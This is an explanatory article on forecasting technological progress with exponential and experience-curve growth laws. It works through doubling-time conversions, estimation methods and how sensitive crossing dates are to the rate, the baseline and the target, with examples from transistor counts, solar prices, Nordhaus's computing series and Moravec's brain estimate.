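# Forecasting technological performance with exponential growth laws, and how much the dates depend on the parameters

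## What is an exponential growth law, and how does it give a date?

An exponential growth law is the assumption that a measure of performance grows by the same factor over equal periods of time. For example, performance might double every two years or improve by 5% every year. Forecasters apply this assumption to quantities such as the speed of vehicles, the price of solar panels and the number of transistors on a chip. They measure the past growth rate, extend it into the future, and find the year in which the quantity would reach a chosen level.

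Chip makers have long used such projections to plan research. Energy planners and investors want to know when one source of electricity will undercut another. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, the astrophysicist René Heller (2017) used a growth law for speed to ask whether it is better to launch a probe to the stars now or wait for a faster one. The most widely used alternative is to ask experts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) recommend using both methods together, but they note that expert opinion can be biased and its accuracy is hard to assess. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

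### Why steady growth makes a straight line

The best-known record of this kind is the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, in a microprocessor. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives the count as 2,308 in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is a 25-million-fold increase, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, so the count doubled every 2.03 years on average. The chart's caption describes these figures as averages, but the notes to the underlying data, in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026), are more exact and explain that where a year has several processors, the series uses the one with the most transistors. The record therefore follows the largest chips of each year, and a typical chip would have fewer transistors.

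The pattern is named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he projected a doubling every year, and in 1975 he slowed the rate to a doubling every two years. Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu stress in Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) that Moore's law is an observation about a long-term trend, not a law of nature. The same is true of every growth law of this type.

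A doubling every 2.03 years amounts to a gain of about 41% a year. Starting from 2,308 transistors, that adds fewer than a thousand in the first year, but the same percentage adds almost 17 billion in the last year of the record. On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, the curve would stay in the bottom 4% for the first forty years and then rise steeply, so the chart would show almost nothing about the 1970s or 1980s.

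A logarithmic axis solves this by spacing values according to their ratio. The distance from 1,000 to 10,000 is the same as the distance from 1 billion to 10 billion, since both are tenfold increases. Steady growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor each year, which adds the same amount to its logarithm, so the graph is a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth. If the line flattens, the percentage gain is shrinking, even though the number of transistors added each year may still be rising.

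Not every technology produces such a line, so a forecaster has to check that a trend exists before extending it. Farmer and Lafond compared long price records for coal, nuclear power and solar modules (the panels without installation). The inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from nuclear plants generally became two or three times more expensive. Solar modules have become cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980.

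### Three ways to write the same law

Let P₀ be performance at the start and P(t) performance after t years. The law then has three common forms:

P(t) = P₀ · 2^(t/h)

P(t) = P₀ · (1 + r)^t

P(t) = P₀ · e^(gt)

Here h is the doubling time, the number of years performance takes to double. The annual growth rate r is the compounded percentage gain per year, written as a fraction in the formula (5% is 0.05). The log growth rate g is the slope of the natural logarithm of performance against time, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Heller uses doubling times and annual percentages, while Farmer and Lafond use the form with e.

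The three forms describe one curve. After a single year they give growth factors of 2^(1/h), 1 + r and e^g, and these must be equal. Solving for one number in terms of another gives the conversions:

r = 2^(1/h) − 1

g = ln(1 + r) = ln 2 / h

h = ln 2 / g = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings from 1. For example, log₂ 8 is 3 because doubling 1 three times gives 8. The table gives the conversions for a range of doubling times.

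| Doubling time (h) | Annual growth rate (r) | Log growth rate (g), per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 1.386 | about 1,050,000-fold |
| 1 year | 100% | 0.693 | 1,024-fold |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 0.347 | 32-fold |
| 5 years | 14.9% | 0.139 | 4-fold |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 0.069 | 2-fold |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 0.046 | 1.6-fold |

When growth is slow, r and g are almost equal, so confusing them does little harm, but they differ more when growth is fast. Someone who reads a log growth rate of 0.347 as "34.7% a year" will calculate a doubling time of 2.3 years, when the correct answer is 2. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the annual percentage is also less accurate for fast growth. It works well at 7% a year, where it gives 10 years, but at 41% it gives 1.7 years instead of about 2.

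Falling costs follow the same formulas, with negative values of r and g. A price that falls by 10% a year has r = −0.10 and g = −0.105, and it halves every 6.6 years. The amount of product a dollar buys then grows by 11% a year (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), so the same data can be reported as a falling price or as rising performance.

### From a rate to a date

To turn the law into a forecast, take the latest value in the record, P₁, measured at date t₁, and a target value P*. The crossing date T is the date at which the extrapolated curve reaches the target. By then T − t₁ years have passed, so

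P₁ · 2^((T − t₁)/h) = P*

Dividing both sides by P₁ and taking the logarithm to base 2 leaves

(T − t₁)/h = log₂(P*/P₁)

and therefore

T = t₁ + h · log₂(P*/P₁)

The lead time is the wait between the date of the latest value and the crossing date. It equals the number of doublings from the latest value, P₁, to the target, P*, multiplied by the doubling time, h, which gives h · log₂(P*/P₁). Adding the lead time to the date of the latest value gives the crossing date. The lead time is ln(P*/P₁) / ln(1 + r) for an annual growth rate r, and ln(P*/P₁) / g for a log growth rate g.

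Suppose a device scored 100 on some measure in 2025, its score doubles every four years, and the target is 3,200. The target is 32 times the latest value, or five doublings, which take 20 years, so the crossing date is 2045. The same method works when the ratio is not a power of two. A target of 1,000 is ten times the latest value, or 3.32 doublings, which take 13.3 years, so the crossing date is in 2038.

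The formula uses the target and the latest value only as a ratio, so the unit of measurement doesn't affect the date. Because the formula takes the logarithm of that ratio, doubling the target from 3,200 to 6,400 delays the date by only one doubling time, from 2045 to 2049.

Transistor counts provide a real example. NVIDIA says Rubin, its current processor for AI data centres, has 336 billion transistors. A line that starts from 58.2 billion in 2021 and doubles every 2.03 years reaches that number in early 2026, after 2.5 doublings (a 5.8-fold increase), and reaches one trillion in 2029. However, Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon joined in a single package. A forecaster who counts each piece as a chip has to halve the figure, which moves it back along the line by exactly one doubling time, here about two years. The older chips in the record need to be counted the same way.

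### What the law leaves open

The formula is exact, but the forecaster must estimate or choose the numbers that go into it, which are called free parameters. Heller describes these as "notoriously hard to determine or predict" and warns that small changes in them have dramatic effects on the forecast.

The growth rate is the obvious parameter, whether the forecaster expresses it as h, r or g. It depends on the baseline values, which are the first and latest values in the record. Solar modules show how much the choice of first value can matter. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That is equivalent to a steady decline of 12.7% a year, compared with the roughly 10% a year they report since 1980. The forecaster uses the latest value twice, first to measure the rate and then as the starting point for the extrapolation.

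The target value is also a choice. A goal such as "cheap enough to compete" or "fast enough to be useful" has to become a number before anyone can calculate a date. "Computing power" needs a definition too, because different measures of it grow at different rates. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, but the computational capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, according to Our World in Data. Over ten years, the slower rate gives a 32-fold gain and the faster one a gain of about 100-fold, so two forecasts of computer progress may differ widely because they use different measures.

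Finally, the forecaster chooses the curve itself. The formula for T assumes a constant growth rate, so it cannot predict a slowdown. Some quantities have a known ceiling. For example, a vehicle already travelling at more than half the speed of light cannot double its speed. Other quantities may follow an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off. The forecaster can also keep a simple curve but replace time with another variable on the horizontal axis.

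### Wright's law: progress by production instead of by the calendar

The main alternative of that kind is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It holds that the unit cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made, and it serves as a stand-in for experience. If C₁ is the cost when cumulative production stands at z₁, then the cost at a later total z is

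C = C₁ · (z/z₁)^(−α)

The exponent α measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of production multiplies cost by 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as the progress ratio. The learning rate is the percentage drop in cost per doubling, 1 − 2^(−α). Solar panels have a learning rate of about 20%, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*, which corresponds to an α of 0.32. A panel that costs $100 today would cost $80 after one doubling of total capacity, $64 after two and about $51 after three. Plotted against production, these costs lie on a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic.

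Wright's law gives a crossing date only when combined with a forecast of how fast production will grow. At a 20% learning rate, the cost halves after 3.1 doublings of production, but those doublings might take six years or sixteen.

When production grows exponentially, Wright's law and the law in time coincide. If cumulative production doubles every 2.1 years, a 20% price drop per doubling equals a 10% drop per year, and price data alone cannot distinguish the two laws. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative production typically follows a fairly smooth exponential trend, which is why forecasts from the two laws tend to perform about equally well. The forecasts diverge when production growth speeds up or slows down. If solar capacity came to take five years to double,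 Wright's law would predict a price decline of 4.4% a year, while the law in time would still predict 10%.

Lafond and colleagues consider the law in time just as good as Wright's law for a business-as-usual forecast, and more convenient because it requires no production figures. Wright's law is more useful for policy. A government considering a subsidy for a technology needs to estimate how the extra production would affect the price, and the law in time doesn't include production.

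The answer depends on the assumption that production causes the fall in cost. Lower costs may also cause more production, because a cheaper product sells more. Lafond and colleagues leave this problem aside in their model, and they cite Funk and Magee, who found that a technology can improve significantly while hardly any production experience accumulates.

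## How is the growth rate estimated from a long record?

Extending a trend requires a single growth rate, but real records change unevenly from year to year. Most forecasters estimate the rate by drawing a line through the first and last values, fitting a line to all the values by least squares, or averaging the year-to-year changes.

To see the differences, suppose an engineer measures a device's performance at years 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the base-2 logarithms of the results are 0, 3, 4, 5 and 10. Each unit on this scale is one doubling, so performance doubled ten times in 40 years, a 1,024-fold increase, with eight of those doublings in the first and last decades. The target value is 20 on the same scale, ten doublings above the latest value.

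### Three estimates from five points

The simplest estimate uses only the first and last values. Performance doubled ten times in 40 years, so the slope is 0.25 doublings a year and the doubling time is 4.0 years. Another ten doublings take another 40 years, which puts the crossing date at year 80. Heller measured the growth of vehicle speeds this way, from one locomotive and one space probe. The method ignores the three middle values, so the answer would have been the same if they had all been 9.

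Least squares uses every value. It finds the line for which the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points have the smallest possible sum. Forecasters fit it to logarithms because a gap on the logarithmic scale is a percentage error, so a 20% miss counts equally in an early year and in a late one. On the raw scale, the latest and largest values would swamp the rest. With t for the year, y for the logarithm of performance and bars for averages, the slope is

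b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

In the example, the average year is 20 and the average value is 4.4. The five products in the numerator are 88, 14, 0, 6 and 112, which sum to 220. The squares in the denominator sum to 1,000. The slope is therefore 0.22 doublings a year, and the doubling time is 1/0.22, or 4.5 years. A least-squares line always passes through the average point, here a value of 4.4 at year 20, so this line has a value of 0 in year 0 and 8.8 in year 40. It reaches 20 in year 91. Its squared gaps sum to 4.8, compared with 7.5 for the line through the first and last points.

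The formula weights each value by its distance from the middle of the record. The value at year 20 shifts the whole line up or down but has no effect on the slope. The values at years 0 and 40 count twice as much as those at years 10 and 30. Least squares therefore reduces the influence of the ends of the record but does not remove it.

Averaging the changes seems to use all the data too. The changes in the example are 3, 1, 1 and 5 doublings per decade, and their mean is 2.5 per decade, or 0.25 a year. That is exactly the slope between the first and last points, and it is no coincidence. For a record with m yearly changes, the mean is

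(1/m) · [(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (yₘ − yₘ₋₁)] = (yₘ − y₀)/m

In a random walk with drift, each year's log change is the drift plus a random shock with a permanent effect. The drift is estimated by averaging the yearly log changes. When these changes are added up, every log value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Farmer and Lafond, who use this estimator, point out that "only two points are needed to estimate the drift". The middle values still show how widely the yearly changes scatter, which a forecaster needs to know to calculate the random walk's forecast errors.

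### Where the projection starts

Which estimate is better depends on whether deviations from the trend are temporary or permanent. In a trend-stationary model, the logarithm of performance follows a fixed straight line plus noise that does not accumulate. A good year is a temporary deviation, so every point helps to locate the line, and the projection should continue from the fitted line. In a random walk with drift, a good year is a permanent gain, so the projection should continue from the latest value.

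In the example, the latest value is 1.2 doublings above the least-squares line. A forecaster who trusts the line expects later values to return to it. One who extends the least-squares slope from the latest value expects the ten doublings to the target to take 4.5 years each, and so predicts that it will be reached in year 85.5.

| Method | Doubling time | Value at year 40 from which the projection starts | Crossing date |
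|---|---|---|---|
| Line through first and last points | 4.0 years | 10 | year 80 |
| Mean of the changes | 4.0 years | 10 | year 80 |
| Least-squares slope from the latest value | 4.5 years | 10 | year 85.5 |
| Least-squares line | 4.5 years | 8.8 | year 91 |

Half of the eleven-year spread comes from the slope and half from the starting point. For more distant targets, the gap due to the slope widens, but the gap due to the starting point stays at about five and a half years.

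Researchers have projected both from the fitted line and from the last data point. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fitted least-squares lines to the costs of 62 technologies and projected from the lines. Solar electricity had become more expensive in the last years of their data, partly because materials cost more, so their forecast drops sharply in its first year. They mention shifting the line to meet the last point, but they kept to the usual practice and found that it gave more stable errors. Two years later, Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk, which starts from the last point, because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods. The starting point should matter most over short periods, since the slope has had little time to change the forecast.

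### Which products, and from which year

The forecaster first decides which products to include in the record. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, collected data on information and energy technologies, in most cases over more than a century, and fitted exponential curves to the highest value in each period. Their record for energy stored per kilogram therefore moves from lead-acid batteries to lithium-polymer ones as the best performer changes. They found progress of 19–37% a year for information technologies and 3–13% for energy technologies. These rates are suited to forecasting when the best device will reach a target. Ordinary devices may reach it much later, and may improve at a different rate.

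The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled a broader sample of 253 devices, from early calculators to personal computers, and rated their speed on a scale where a person calculating by hand scores 1. He also examined the fastest supercomputers, whose record speed rose from 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006. That speed grew at a compounded rate of 87% a year, doubling every 1.1 years. This was faster than the growth in his sample of smaller machines, but he thinks the builders had probably tuned the supercomputers to the benchmark.

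The start year mattered even more. The table shows Nordhaus's log growth rates for computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar and the corresponding doubling times.

| Period | Log growth rate, per year | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–2006 | 19.1% | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| 1945–2006 | 45% | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.9 years | 19 years |
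| 1980–2006 | 64% | 1.1 years | 11 years |

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier draft, estimates compound growth of 30–35% a year from 1900, or a doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years. Most of the difference from the estimate that starts in 1850 comes from the slow growth between 1850 and 1900.

To see when the pace changed, Nordhaus used spline regression, which fits a line that can bend at chosen years. He allowed the logarithm of cost per computation to change slope in 1945 and every ten years after that. Until 1945 the slope was −0.006, a fall in cost of 0.6% a year. The bend in 1945 added −0.445 to that slope, so cost fell by 45.1% a year over the next decade. It fell by 21.6% a year in 1975–1985 and by 74.3% a year in 1985–1995. A separate test put the most likely date of the first big break at 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

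The average growth rate since 1850 is therefore lower than the rate in any decade after 1945 and far higher than the rate in any earlier period. Errors in the early data cannot explain the difference between the two periods. Estimates of the speed of early machines differ by up to a factor of three, but an error that large in the 1850 value would change a 156-year average by only 0.7 percentage points.

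Farmer and Lafond tested whether it is better to use only recent data by estimating the drift in their cost records from windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. The forecast errors shrank as the window grew, so in records of that length the oldest data still helped. Nordhaus's series is much longer and contains an obvious break. Both findings are consistent with using all the data since the last clear break, but choosing that break after seeing the data also changes the forecast date.

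Differences in start date and method can add up to a large gap between estimates. For calculations per second, Koh and Magee report progress of 36.8% a year from 1890 to 2004, while Nordhaus gives 18.3% from 1850 to 2006. Starting Nordhaus's record around 1890, when a typical calculator was about 6.5 times as fast as a person, would raise his figure to roughly 23%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the method, since Koh and Magee fitted a curve to the record-setters and Nordhaus compared the two ends of his series.

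### Prices, costs and inflation

Many records track prices, and the estimated rate depends on whether those prices are adjusted for inflation. The 12.7% yearly decline in solar prices between 1956 and 2013 is adjusted. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt cost $256 in 1956 in the dollars of the time, and starting from that figure gives a decline of 9.6% a year. At that rate, the price halves every 6.9 years instead of every 5.1.

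The choice of inflation measure also matters over long periods. Nordhaus found that between 1850 and 2006 computing became cheaper by a factor of 7.1 trillion relative to general prices, but by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages. The yearly rates are 19.1% and 20.6%, a small difference that compounds to a factor of ten over a century and a half.

Adjusting for quality is harder. Government statisticians often use hedonic price indexes, which estimate what each feature is worth to buyers and remove the value of improvements from the price. By the official index, the price of American personal computers fell by 28.6% a year between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus divided the price of a whole computer by its speed and found a fall of 57.5% a year for 1990–2002. These rates imply halving times of 2.4 and 1.2 years for similar goods in largely the same years.

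Nordhaus suggests two reasons why the official price indexes fall more slowly than his measure. First, the indexes follow the prices of components and features, while he measures the cost of completing a task. Second, computers had come to do much more than calculate. A Dell computer that sold for $809 in late 2005 contained a $218 processor, and the rest paid for things like the hard drive, the software and the casing. An index that values those extras correctly should fall more slowly than the cost of calculation alone, because they got cheaper more slowly than processors did.

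Quality can also improve in ways that make a technology look stagnant. Koh and Magee found very little progress in engine power per dollar over about 60 years. They suggest this is because engines had to become quieter, cleaner and more fuel-efficient, which cost money without adding power. What counts as one unit can also change over time. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades, although both count as one transistor.

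A price includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of production, and it can rise with demand even while the technology improves. Farmer and Lafond had to mix the two, since most of their records are costs and a few are prices, and they treat the mixture as extra noise. Price is the right series for estimating when buyers will switch, but cost is a closer measure of how fast the technology itself improves.

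### What counts as performance

Some measures are related by a formula. A vehicle's kinetic energy, for example, is proportional to the square of its speed, at least well below the speed of light. Squaring a quantity doubles its logarithm, so the slope for energy is twice the slope for speed. If speed doubles every 15 years, energy doubles every 7.5, as Heller's equations show. Either measure gives the same crossing date, provided the forecaster uses it for both the rate and the target. A target of 32 times today's speed is five doublings away, which take 75 years. The same target in energy is 1,024 times today's level, or ten doublings, which also take 75 years.

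Most measures have no such fixed relation. For electricity transmission, Koh and Magee multiplied the power a line carries by the distance it covers. This measure grew by 13.2% a year, but per dollar of construction cost it grew by only 4.3%, because longer and more powerful lines were more expensive to build. Koh and Magee admit that the cost data are weak, but they consider the slow growth real. The doubling time is about 5 years for an engineer asking what is possible and about 16 years for an investor asking what is affordable.

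Recent figures for computer processors diverge even more. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with industry benchmarks for processors. Throughput benchmarks count how many tasks a system completes in a given time, which favours chips with many cores, while single-task benchmarks time one task. On the throughput benchmark for whole-number arithmetic, the cost of computation halved every 5.9 years between 2015 and 2022. On the single-task benchmark for arithmetic with decimals, it rose at a rate that would double it in five years. Coyle and Hampton suspect that growing demand for that kind of computing, which AI uses heavily, caused part of the increase.

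They then added graphics processors, the chips that perform much of the computation in AI, and had to assume what share of all computing these chips perform. They set the share at 1% in 2006 and had it grow by either 10% or 30% a year. For 2015–2022, the combined cost halves every 16 years with 10% growth and every 3.6 years with 30% growth.

Progress in AI can also be measured in several ways. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. The size of the smallest model that can solve a given hard problem halves every three months, and the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months. In two years at these rates, training computation grows 16- to 28-fold, model size shrinks by a factor of 256,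 and task difficulty grows 11-fold.

Comparing published rates also requires knowing which logarithm was used to calculate them. Coyle and Hampton use logarithms to base 10 and list a decline of 25.4% a year in the cost of whole-number throughput for 2000–2005. Nordhaus's figure of 57.5% for 1990–2002 uses natural logarithms. Multiplying Coyle and Hampton's figure by 2.303 converts it to natural logarithms and gives 58.6%, so the pace was about the same, even though they priced processors and he priced whole computers. The chapter *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* puts the growth in transistors per chip between 1971 and 2000 at 34% a year, which is a log growth rate equivalent to a compounded gain of 40% a year.

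### From an interval for the slope to an interval for the doubling time

A least-squares fit also estimates the uncertainty in the slope from the scatter around the line. In the five-point example, the slope is 0.22 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.04. With so few points, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side, from 0.09 to 0.35. This calculation assumes that the deviations from the line are independent. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, the true uncertainty is usually larger.

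The interval for the doubling time is asymmetric because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope, whose interval is symmetric. Taking the reciprocals of the two ends of the slope's interval gives 2.9 and 10.8 years, around a central estimate of 4.5. The doubling time could therefore be up to 1.7 years shorter than the estimate or up to 6.2 years longer. The lead time is proportional to the doubling time, so its interval is equally asymmetric. If the threshold is ten doublings above the latest value, the crossing date would lie between year 69 and year 148.

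For a log growth rate g with an interval from g₁ to g₂, both positive, the rule is

ln 2 / g₂ ≤ h ≤ ln 2 / g₁

A faster growth rate gives a shorter doubling time, so the upper end of the growth rate range gives the lower end of the doubling time range, and vice versa. The table shows the rule applied to Koh and Magee's energy data, with their annual rates treated as log growth rates.

| Measure | Annual rate, with 95% interval | Doubling time | Interval for the doubling time |
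|---|---|---|---|
| Power per litre of engine or motor | 4.6 ± 0.3% | 15 years | 14 to 16 years |
| Energy stored per kilogram | 2.8 ± 0.4% | 25 years | 22 to 29 years |
| Engine or motor power per dollar | 6.4 ± 2.2% | 11 years | 8 to 17 years |
| Transmitted power × distance, per dollar | 4.3 ± 2.2% | 16 years | 11 to 33 years |

The interval for the doubling time is more lopsided when the uncertainty is large compared with the growth rate itself. Power per litre has a narrow interval, so "15 years, give or take one" is a reasonable summary of its doubling time. The same shorthand would mislead for transmission per dollar, where the best estimate is 16 years and the interval runs from 11 to 33. The midpoint of that interval is 22 years, and a range of 16 ± 11 years would include doubling times of 5 to 10 years, which the data rule out.

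When the interval for the slope includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit. Coyle and Hampton's single-task test for whole-number arithmetic is an example. Between 2015 and 2022 the cost of computation fell by 2.4% a year in base-10 logarithms, with an interval from a fall of 5.7% to a rise of 0.9%. The central estimate gives a halving time of 12.5 years, and the fastest plausible fall gives 5.3 years. The interval also includes no change, in which case the cost would never halve, and extends to a rise that would double it in 34 years. The data therefore support a halving time of at least 5.3 years but do not establish that the cost was falling.

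## How far does the date move when the rate, the baseline or the target changes?

A growth rate estimated from a real record has some error, as do the latest value and the target. The formula for the crossing date, T = t₁ + h · log₂(P*/P₁), converts each error into a number of years. A given percentage error in the latest value or the target moves the date by the same amount however far away the target is, while an error in the rate moves it more when the target is further away.

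### Errors in the latest value or the target

Suppose a forecaster sets the target too low by a factor of k. The true target, kP*, is then log₂ k doublings further away. With the growth rate held fixed, the date moves back by

ΔT = h · log₂ k

A latest value that is too high by a factor of k causes the same delay, because only the ratio of the target to the latest value enters the formula. If performance doubles every two years, a twofold error delays the date by two years and a tenfold error by 6.6 years, however far away the target is.

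The target needs to be more precise when the technology improves slowly. If performance doubles every 15 years, a tenfold error in the target moves the date by about 50 years. A target that is right only to within a factor of ten is often good enough for forecasting computing power, but not for forecasting vehicle speeds.

### Errors in the rate

If a target is n doublings away and each doubling takes time h, the lead time L is h · n, so a doubling time that is 10% too short makes the lead time 10% too short. That is an error of one year for a target ten years away and ten years for a target a century away. When the target is ten doublings away, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date as much as a twofold error in the baseline or target value. The error in the doubling time matters more for targets further away than that, and less for closer ones.

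Forecasters often quote growth as an annual percentage. An error of one percentage point moves the forecast date far more when growth is slow than when it is fast. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain, or 9.97 doublings, takes at various rates.

| Annual growth rate | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years if the rate is one point higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 349 | 234 | 115 years |
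| 5% | 142 | 119 | 23 years |
| 10% | 72.5 | 66.2 | 6.3 years |
| 25% | 31.0 | 29.9 | 1.1 years |
| 40% | 20.5 | 20.1 | 0.4 years |

Raising the growth rate from 5% to 6% a year brings the date forward by 23 years, but raising it from 40% to 41% does so by only about five months. The shift is larger at 5% because one point is a fifth of that rate, compared with a fortieth of a 40% rate, and because the wait is seven times as long. When growth is slow, halving the rate roughly quadruples the shift from one percentage point.

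Projected performance on a fixed date is almost as sensitive to a one-point change in the growth rate when growth is fast as when it is slow. After 100 years, growth of 5% a year multiplies performance by 132 and growth of 6% multiplies it by 339, so the two projections differ by a factor of 2.6. At 40% and 41%, they differ by a factor of 2.0. But a technology growing at 5% a year needs 19 years to make up a factor of 2.6, while one growing at 40% makes up a factor of 2.0 in about two years. A forecast for a fast-growing technology can therefore be badly wrong about the level and nearly right about the date. A company needs the level to decide how much computing capacity to build, and the date to decide when to enter a market.

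A growth rate estimated from a short record can be very uncertain, even when growth is fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At the central rate a thousandfold gain takes 17 years, and across the interval it takes 14 to 22. Growth within those three years varied far more than the interval suggests. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Extrapolating only the earlier part gives 119 years for a thousandfold gain, while extrapolating only the later part gives ten.

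### When the latest value also sets the rate

So far the rate has stayed fixed while a value changed. That is impossible if the forecaster takes the rate from the first and last values. Suppose a record covers R years and m doublings. The doubling time is then R/m, and the lead time is

L = R · n/m

In words, the lead time is the length of the record multiplied by the doublings still needed and divided by the doublings observed. If the latest value is too high, the true record contains fewer doublings than the forecaster thinks, and more remain to be done. The error counts twice. For a small error of factor k, the shift in the date is approximately

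ΔT ≈ h · log₂ k · (1 + n/m)

The 1 comes from the starting point and the n/m from the rate. The table gives the exact formula's results for a record of ten doublings in 40 years and a target ten doublings further on.

| Correction | Doublings observed | Doublings needed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 40 years |
| The target is twice as high | 10 | 11 | 44 years |
| The first value is twice as high | 9 | 10 | 44.4 years |
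| The latest value is half as high | 9 | 11 | 48.9 years |

An error in the latest value also changes the estimated rate, but this adds little to the error in the date when the record is long and the projection short. Transistor counts doubled 24.6 times between 1971 and 2021, and one trillion transistors per chip is only 4.1 doublings above the 2021 value. Halving the 2021 count would delay the projected date by 2.5 years, with only about five months of that due to the slower rate and the rest to the lower starting point. A long record also makes the rate less sensitive to errors in individual values. In the 211-year record of vehicle speeds that Heller extended towards interstellar flight, a twofold error at either end changes the 15-year doubling time by only about a year. With a short record and a distant target, the ratio of doublings still needed to doublings recorded, n/m, can be well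 above 1, and most of the error in the date then comes from the rate.

Even the date of a past event can depend on how the data are analysed. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) dates the "cross-over" in the performance of Internet audio to 1998 from the actual data points. An exponential fit to all the data gives 1996, and a fit to the data from 1995 onwards gives 2001. For Internet video, the same three methods give 2002, 2001 and 2002. The five-year spread for audio is large for a past event, but the differences were too small to overturn the hypothesis under test.

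### Combining the errors

A forecaster usually has some uncertainty about both the doubling time and the number of doublings needed. If the two errors are independent and fairly small, the variance of the lead time (the square of its standard deviation) is approximately

Var(L) ≈ n² · Var(h) + h² · Var(n)

The crossing date has the same variance as the lead time, provided the forecaster knows the date of the latest value. Suppose the doubling time is 2.5 years with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the target is ten doublings away with a standard deviation of 2. The lead time is then 25 years. The doubling time contributes 10 × 0.3 = 3 years of uncertainty, and the target contributes 2.5 × 2 = 5 years. Variances add, so the total is √(9 + 25), or about 5.8 years.

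The breakdown helps decide what to study next. Halving the uncertainty in the doubling time would reduce the total only to 5.2 years, while halving the uncertainty in the target would reduce it to 3.9. If the target were 40 doublings away, the doubling time would contribute 12 years and the target still only 5, so better growth data would help more. The formula covers only errors in the inputs, not shocks that speed up or slow down the technology before the crossing date.

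Treating the errors as independent is reasonable when the rate and the target come from different fields, such as chip prices and neuroscience, but not when the rate and the starting point come from the same fitted line. An error in the slope tilts the line around the average point of the data, so if chance makes the slope too steep, the line is too low at the start of the record and too high at the end. A forecast projected from the end of that line starts too high and rises too fast, and both errors make the predicted date too early.

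Allowing for this link gives a different formula for the variance of the date:

Var(T) ≈ (s²/b²) · [1/N + (T − t̄)²/S]

Here b is the slope in doublings per year, s² is the variance of the scatter around the line, and N is the number of points. S is the sum of the squared distances of the years from their average, t̄. In the earlier five-point example, b was 0.22, s² was 1.6, t̄ was 20, and S was 1,000. The line reached the target in year 91, and the formula gives that date a standard deviation of 13 years.

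Ignoring the link can raise or lower this figure. Treating the errors in the slope and in the line's value at year 0 as independent gives 17 years, while doing the same with the line's value at year 40 gives 10. The data and the line are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the missing covariance, which measures how the two errors move together. The covariance is negative at year 0, zero at year 20 (the average year) and positive at year 40.

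These approximations also assume that growth is well above zero. As the log growth rate g approaches zero, the lead time grows without limit. If the forecaster cannot rule out values of g arbitrarily close to zero, the probability that the lead time exceeds t years eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. A lead time of more than 400 years is then about half as likely as one of more than 200. The average lead time is infinite, and no variance exists.

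*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a model of an "intelligence explosion", in which progress speeds itself up once a growth parameter exceeds a critical value. The closer the parameter is to that value, the longer the wait. With an illustrative distribution for the parameter, and counting only the cases above the critical value, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. The paper does not present these numbers as a forecast, but they show why a median with percentiles is a safer summary than a mean with a standard deviation when growth might be close to a threshold.

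### An uncertain target: the computing power of a human brain

A well-known example of an uncertain target is the computing power needed to match a human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

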